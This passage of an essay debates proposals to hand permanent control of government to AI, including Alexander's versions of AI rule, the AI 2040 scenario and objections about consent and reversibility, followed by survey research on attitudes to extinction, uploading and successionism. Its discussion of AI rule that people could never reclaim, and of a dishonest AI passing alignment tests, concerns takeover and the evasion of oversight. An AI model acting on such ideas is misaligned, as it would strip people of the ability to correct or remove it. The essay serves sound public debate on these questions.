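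This reply depends on people continuing to want one another. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) finds almost no satisfying answer to how we might remain useful to each other, and thinks even our relationships look uncertain. If the girl came to prefer an AI that never missed a play and never lost its temper, her father would lose that purpose too. The reply also offers little to someone who has no family or close friends and who used to be needed at work.

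People also find purpose in changing how their society works. A woman who campaigns for a law can influence whether it passes, but not if an AI will make the same decision whatever she does.

### Government as a service

In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Scott Alexander defended handover, which would give AI lasting control over humanity's direction. He thinks critics confuse it with successionism, in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

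Alexander treats the state as a service that provides public order, redistribution and coordination. We will let robots collect rubbish if they do it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat robot legislators differently if they make better laws. He suspects people resist the idea because they want leaders of their own kind, so they can feel good about being on top.

Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", addresses a real danger. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that AI workers and soldiers, unlike human ones, would not refuse a tyrant's orders. A president who controlled them could stage a coup at any time, and if their orders required three officials to agree, those three could divide the world among themselves. Alexander would therefore make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. He accepts that this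 is already a form of handover, although we now depend on human soldiers in much the same way.

The name seems to refer to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. The precedent is somewhat worrying, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and said it did so to save the republic. AI soldiers loyal to an ideal would, like human ones, have to decide for themselves when it is in danger.

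In the second version, Alexander imagines a presidential election in 2028 in which four well-known politicians run against "Claude 10", an AI that can't lie, wants nothing for itself and shares more of your opinions than any of the others. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them, so he sees no reason to insist on a human one. In the third version, every citizen trains an AI to negotiate and vote as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare, and she can override it. In the fifth, which Alexander calls "God", people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

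These versions differ most in how people could take power back.

| Version | What the AI does | How people could take power back |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Controls the weapons and defends democracy | They can change the government, but not an army that refuses to go |
| President Claude | Governs after winning an election | They can vote it out, if the army accepts the result |
| Parliament of angels | Negotiates and votes for each citizen | Each citizen can override her own AI |
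| God | Arranges the world | They can't, unless the AI lets them |

The comparison with rubbish collection works for the third version but not the fifth, because a city can dismiss a bad contractor, whereas nobody could dismiss a godlike AI. The Obama example has the same weakness, because his voters knew he would have to face them again in four years and leave after eight. Someone could vote for Claude 10 under the same limits and still refuse to make it ruler forever.

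Government also differs from rubbish collection because people disagree about what they want from it. Nearly everyone wants clean streets, but if half a town wants to build houses on a meadow and the other half wants to keep it, no amount of competence will reveal the right answer. An AI might find a compromise that both sides liked better than any they could have found themselves. Some residents would still prefer to have settled the matter with their neighbours, which a service provider can't do for them.

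### The AI 2040 proposal

Alexander's versions leave open how the world might get there. The most detailed answer is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. They present the scenario, also called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which would allow time to solve alignment.

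In the scenario, a "Citizen's Dividend" helps make the average person about 200 times wealthier during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quotes. But the scenario ends in the handover that Torres described. Teslo calls the scenario the most concrete account of the idea.

The delay and the handover are separate proposals. Someone who rejects the handover could still want the extra ten years, perhaps to find a different ending. Alexander also supports a delay. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he thinks a global pause would be the best plan, but he doesn't expect one and wants to prepare for a future without it.

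### Against handing over

Teslo published her reply to such plans on 11 November. An employee of a large AI company had told her that he would prefer a different outcome to permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. She argues that even the optimistic visions leave little room for self-determination. People would become "the comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer directed. She can't see what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

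Her last question is the hardest for Alexander, because the strongest version of his case assumes people have already satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. He can reply that he is asking what we should do *if* we knew it was aligned, and that it is unhelpful to keep answering that we wouldn't know. That reply is fair in a thought experiment, but people making the actual choice would have to rely on tests that a dishonest AI might also pass, and a mistake could be permanent.

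Zhou objects even to a perfectly trustworthy ruler. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control. A ruler who ended that struggle forever would therefore create permanent losers, and they would be right to resist. He states for the record, "I do not consent." He may overstate this, since people accept permanent defeats on many questions, such as whether to bring back duelling. They accept them more easily, though, when they could in principle reopen the question.

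Ideas like Alexander's seem to be much more popular among people who work on AI than among everyone else. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate (not a survey result) that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that just over 2,000 Americans surveyed by the polling firm Blue Rose Research did not find Silicon Valley's visions of utopia desirable.

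### Whether the companies have an alternative

The heads of the AI companies mostly say they don't want a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one and that he wants all humans to have greater agency (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his post). In late November, Axios reported that rival executives were criticizing the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also mentioned a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

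Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this. He replied that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same applies to rule by AI. He also distinguishes running the world from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Connor Williams does not believe him, and thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. A slide from 2023 is weak evidence against a view that Amodei has defended at length and in public, though it is harder to tell whether his company could act on that view.

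*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues instead that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. People who can vote only on how to use a technology have less control over it than people who can also reject it. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Asked on CBS whether he would hand the technology over to the government, Amodei suggested some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, which he said would take years of work.

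On 4 December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI companies know handing control to AI is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every other plan that involves building superintelligence either leads to something worse or soon fails, and the only alternative he knows of is not to build it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed that humans could stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of the dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know how to do that.

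Mowshowitz is probably right that human control would be unstable without such a cap. If one company checks every important decision and its rival lets an AI decide, the rival will usually move faster, and the first company will be under pressure to stop checking. But his alternative may not be stable either. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within seventy years.

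However, a failed permanent handover would be worse than a failed ban. If a ban failed, people would face roughly the choice they face now, perhaps with better knowledge of how to make AI safe, whereas a permanent handover that went wrong would leave them no choice. People who are unsure which plan is best therefore have a reason to try the ban first, unless its failure would leave the technology in worse hands.

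Keeping humans in charge would not necessarily preserve most people's self-determination. If ten officials controlled a superintelligence, a farmer in Kenya would have no more influence than if an AI ruled, and might well be treated worse. Alexander's fear of tyrants is therefore a good argument against some forms of human control, but it doesn't show that the farmer should accept an AI he can never vote out.

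### Who may consent for everyone

Uploading a mind can be as irreversible as a handover of control, but someone who uploads takes the risk for herself, and others can refuse. Someone who chooses enhancement instead can usually stop after any step. A handover would bind everyone, including people who had never heard of it, and nobody could leave.

There may be limits even to what one person can choose to give up. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include selling yourself into slavery, because you would give up the liberty that was our reason for respecting your choice. People who handed control to a benevolent AI would also be using one decision to give up all later ones of the same kind, although the AI would not be a slave owner and they might be freer in daily life than they are now.

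We let majorities bind people who disagree. After an election, the losers have to obey laws they voted against, and most of them think this is fair. Losing is easier to accept because they can campaign again and some of them can emigrate. A permanent handover of control would remove both options for everyone who opposed it, which would be 3.2 billion people if 60% of eight billion voted in favor.

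A handover would also affect people not yet born. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation has no right to bind the next. Few countries have followed his advice, but most allow later generations to amend what they inherit, which children born after a handover could not do.

Some people hope to answer this with a different kind of consent. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, thinks this already includes consent. His guest Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replies that Yudkowsky's team meant to build the AI and act before asking anyone, and that this would have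 been a coup. Shapira believes Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer.

Elmore is right that an imagined agreement is not an agreement. A surgeon may think a patient would accept an operation if she understood it better. That is a reason to explain the operation to her again, but the surgeon still cannot operate while she is awake, competent and refusing. Similarly, an AI that could predict what we would want after more thought could tell us and let us decide.

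An argument published by Forethought, a research organization, would widen this gap further. It favours handing control to AIs that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ greatly from what people do now. AIs that only mirrored human values might preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century forever. This danger is serious, as a slave-owning society that had handed its values to obedient machines would have done something terrible. But nobody can give informed consent to conclusions that the AI hasn't reached yet. Leaving people free to change their minds would also avoid making today's mistakes permanent, although change would be slower and might not be for the better.

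One compromise is for people to lend an AI certain powers for ten years, then vote on whether to renew, keeping enough independent force to enforce the result. This would be much easier to justify than a permanent handover, but it might become permanent anyway. If each renewal carried a 1% chance that people would permanently lose the ability to take their power back, the chance that they still could after a hundred renewals would be about 37%. They might also forget how to govern long before then, leaving them with nothing to replace the AI.

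In the AI 2040 scenario, the few who decide are two governments, which make the decisive choice to slow down but together rule only about a fifth of the world's population. The delay applies to everyone else too, including people who will die before it ends. A man with a fatal disease could say that he never consented to wait, and his death would be as irreversible as handing control to AI. His complaint is a strong reason to keep using AI in medicine during the delay, but a weaker reason to let AI govern, because an AI might find a cure without having political or military power. If only a superintelligence could cure him, and nobody could build one and stay in control of it, he and a healthy twenty-year-old would have opposite interests, and neither could consent for the other.

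## What people fear, and whether psychology explains it away

Psychologists and pollsters have asked people about extinction, brain implants and uploading, and the answers give some idea of what people would mind losing. These questions are narrower than whether people would accept an artificial successor, which no government has asked its citizens. Critics on both sides also use psychology to argue that their opponents' fears or hopes have little to do with the evidence.

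### How bad people think extinction would be

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater loss was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only a war that killed everyone would leave humanity without a future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this on 1,251 British people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using 80% dead instead of 99% so that recovery would seem plausible. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. In a world of eight billion people, the first 80% means 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20% means 1.6 billion more, so anyone who counts only deaths should agree with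 the majority.

Other participants read different versions. The table gives the share who thought the step to 100% was worse. The other samples were 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
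| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The sterility version comes closest to a transition that leaves no humans but kills nobody. It doubled the share of British participants who thought losing the last fifth of humanity was worse than losing the first four fifths. The share rose less among Americans, and that rise could be due to chance. So the killing seems to distract some people from the end of the species, but even without it, most participants did not think losing the last fifth was worse.

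The promise of a utopia had the largest effect. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care how good the future would be but tend not to think about it unprompted. That is probably right, but the utopia version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not mention, and some may have been responding to that. The utopia was also a human one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be consoled if artificial successors preserved our knowledge and culture and had a splendid future of their own.

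More recent work suggests that a sizeable minority don't think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans in March 2024 about humanity dying out within a century. Of these, 66% called it bad, 7% good and 27% neither. Answers from 143 people in China a year earlier were similar. In a separate American sample, the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

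The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the difference could be due to chance. The median American said the risk would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. These answers date from before the AI incidents of 2026, so people may be more worried now.

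### Superintelligence and brain implants

People are warier when the question is about AI. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its wording deserves scrutiny, but biased wording alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. In a 2026 Blue Rose Research survey, Americans also disliked Silicon Valley's visions of utopia.

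In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 Americans about one form of merging with machines, brain implants that would let people process information much faster. Of those surveyed, 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good, and 78% would not want an implant themselves. The survey took place before Neuralink had put a device in anyone's brain, and the question was about making healthy people cleverer, not about restoring speech to patients like Casey Harrell.

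None of these polls separates the fear of being killed from the fear of being replaced. Someone who opposes superhuman AI may expect it to kill her, take her job or make her grandchildren irrelevant.

### Who condemns mind uploading

Researchers have studied attitudes to uploading more closely. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people a story based on Moravec's procedure. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines, which replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how much they approved of what he did.

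The four samples were 268 Americans online, 160 and then 221 visitors to a Finnish library, and 303 members of Finnish student associations. In all four, science-fiction enthusiasts approved more of mind uploading, and people who cared about moral purity (for example, those who value chastity) approved less. In the two samples where Laakasuo and colleagues measured sexual disgust, people who were prone to it also approved less. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference.

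These effects are small. Among the students, approval would differ by only about one point out of seven between people at the bottom and top of the sexual-disgust scale. Disgust, purity and science fiction together explained about 9% of the variation in that sample, and no model in any sample explained more than about a third.

Nobody knows why sexual disgust should matter. *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a University of Helsinki release, quotes Laakasuo suggesting that the reaction may be reasonable because nobody can have biological children with an upload. He later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeated the finding many times but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

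People approved of the upload about equally whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether or not his heart stopped. But in every version he woke up afterwards, so the story assumed that he survived. The experiments therefore measure how people feel about a successful upload, and provide little evidence about whether they would expect to survive one.

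### What philosophers think happens to the person

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers offered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including whether mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, is survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death and 27% towards survival. A lack of desire to live longer does not explain this result, since about 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

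These answers are more pessimistic than the 2009 ones about a teletransporter, which I used earlier to illustrate Agar's wager. Among philosophers who took a side on uploading, a third chose survival. If that were your chance of surviving, life as an upload would have to be three times as good as your alternative to justify the risk. Some who answered "death" presumably doubt that the upload would be conscious, so multiplying this third by a separate estimate for machine consciousness would count that doubt twice.

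### How often people call AI our successor

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments rather than opinions. They took the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used AI models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into premises and conclusions. Two models worked independently, and a third combined their results. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

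The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Six speakers made seven arguments that AI will become our successor species. They argued roughly that AI will match or exceed us in most kinds of thinking, humans will stop contributing anything necessary, and AI will take over the dominant role on Earth. Twelve speakers made fourteen arguments that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

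Whether a forecast is classed as optimistic or pessimistic can depend on what the speaker values. Four speakers argued that machines can carry life from Earth to the stars even if biological humans die, and Koçak and colleagues class this as optimistic. They class two others as pessimistic for arguing that humans are too fragile to survive over cosmic timescales but machines are not. The forecasts are nearly the same, and the speakers differ mainly in whether they regard the machines as a continuation of us.

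On existential risk as a whole, however, values seem to matter less. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which they first disagreed. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what and 26% were about forecasts, while only 11% were about what is good or bad. The counts come from people whom one podcaster chose to interview, so they don't measure how common each view is. They also cover only the reasons people gave, and a guest who wanted AI to be safe might express that wish as a forecast that it will be.

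### Explaining the fear away

Some of the podcast guests offered psychological explanations of other people's fear. Two said that a century of stories about robot takeovers had taught people to expect one. One attributed the warnings to the status anxiety of men used to being the cleverest person in the room, and another compared the warnings to a new religion. By contrast, six speakers blamed the lack of precautions on complacency and denial, which they attributed partly to researchers finding the risks unsettling to think about.

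The comparison with religion has some basis. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argues that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. But that tradition includes both destruction and salvation, so if the resemblance discredits Soares's warning that everyone will die, it also discredits Kurzweil's promise that people need not die. The belief that nothing dramatic will happen has an obvious psychological source too, since nothing of the kind has happened before.

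Disgust is a more specific explanation, at least for uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues mention Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics and condemned technologies of this kind partly because they disgusted him. Kass believed in a "wisdom of repugnance", meaning that revulsion can alert us to a wrong before we can explain it. Sometimes it can, but disgust at a new medical technique often fades once people know someone who has used it. Kass also objected to in vitro fertilization in the early 1970s, and since then more than ten million children have been born from it without the harms that critics feared.

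Still, disgust can't explain much of the fear of uploading. On average, participants in the experiments rated the scientist's actions below 3 out of 7 for disgust. Philosophers who call uploading death usually rely on arguments such as the problem of the copy, which don't depend on whether people find the procedure disgusting.

Status quo bias may explain some fear of enhancement, and the Reversal Test can help detect it. But neither gives a woman reason to doubt that she loves her sister and would hate to stop loving her.

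### Explaining the hope away

Kurzweil's critics often say that he believes in the Singularity because he can't accept death. His father died of heart disease when he was 22. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's papers and hopes AI can use them to recreate something of him. For years he also took well over a hundred pills a day to live until medicine could stop ageing. He will turn 97 in 2045, the year he expects the Singularity.

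Some evidence links fear of death to approval of uploading. In the second Finnish library sample, the only one in which Laakasuo and colleagues measured fear of death, people who feared death more also approved of uploading more, although the effect was no longer clear once the analysis included disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. But they describe higher scores on the suicide scale as indicating approval of suicide, which would reverse that finding.

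*Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger survey, of 1,007 people, using a similar story. Those who believed death is the end gave the scientist an average approval of 4.6 out of 7, those who were unsure gave 4.2, and those who believed in an afterlife gave 3.9. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less. These differences are modest. They may mean that uploading appeals most to people with no other hope of surviving death, as a substitute for religion, but believers might instead think a computer can't hold a soul. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

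If forecasters' predictions reflect a hope that AI will save them from death, they should tend to place the arrival of human-level AI shortly before they expect to die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of 95 dated predictions and did not find it. Wishful thinking may still influence Kurzweil, but it doesn't seem to explain forecasters' expectations in general.

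In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why some people welcome humanity's replacement by AI. Someone who builds AI wants to see herself as good, but she has also heard that her work might kill everyone. Other people already grieve over a future in which their skills no longer matter. He argues that ideas that relieve this tension spread whether or not they are true. If people believe that AIs are our children, or that their victory is inevitable, they can see the builder as a hero and the loss as no tragedy. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the technology, and to grow as superintelligence approaches.

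Kulveit's account is plausible, but he gives no data. A survey could test it by checking whether successionism is more common among AI developers than among equally well-informed people in other fields. The result would still be hard to interpret, because people who already welcome artificial successors may be more likely to take jobs in AI development. The tension he describes also can't explain why someone becomes a successionist rather than an ordinary optimist, because he says it could also lead a builder to think that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. He accepts that these responses are more common than successionism.

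One reader objected that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since a person who warns of doom also gets to be a hero, belongs to a close community and has an explanation for why outsiders disagree. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about those ideas and had made notes on them. The reader also complained that it is bad form to analyse your opponents' minds before answering their arguments. Kulveit openly says that he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he leaves the case for that mostly to an appendix.

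### When the origin of a belief matters

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are not a reliable source of chemical knowledge, but nobody rejects the ring for that reason, because later experiments confirmed it. The origin of a belief stops mattering once there is good evidence that doesn't depend on it.

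A person's motive for a belief matters more when we are relying on their judgement. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that artificial successors would be good, and a friend who builds AI tells you that they would. If she would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 75%. If you then learn that she needs to believe it to sleep at night, and would say it 80% of the time even if it were false, your estimate should be only about 53%. Her motive makes her opinion nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 50%, because a comforting belief is not especially likely to be false.

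By the same reasoning, warnings deserve more weight when they come from people with a motive to deny the danger. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so on Kulveit's account they should be looking for reassurance, yet both warn of disaster. LeCun would answer that companies can profit from such warnings if the warnings lead to rules that keep out competitors. The weight these warnings deserve depends partly on which motive is stronger, but people who doubt Hubinger and Christiano can still examine the Hugging Face incident for themselves.

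Questions of value are harder, because no experiment can show whether a world without humans would be a loss. Our reactions are a large part of the evidence, so we need to know what causes them. One useful check is whether a reaction changes when the morally relevant facts change. We could ignore a man's objection to an upload if he objected only because the computer was ugly and would stop once it was painted. But if a woman objects because the upload would not love her daughter, and would stop objecting if it did, her fear depends on something she has reason to care about. Evolution probably gave her that love because it helped her ancestors' children survive, but knowing this gives her no reason to love her daughter less.

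Hope for survival by uploading is more vulnerable to this kind of doubt than most of the other beliefs. Kurzweil will find out if he is wrong about the price of computing power. But if a dying woman believes the upload will be her mainly because she is terrified of death, nothing that happens afterwards will correct her, since the upload will say she was right. She may still have good reason to take the chance, because she has so little to lose, but she should not treat her confidence as evidence that it will work.
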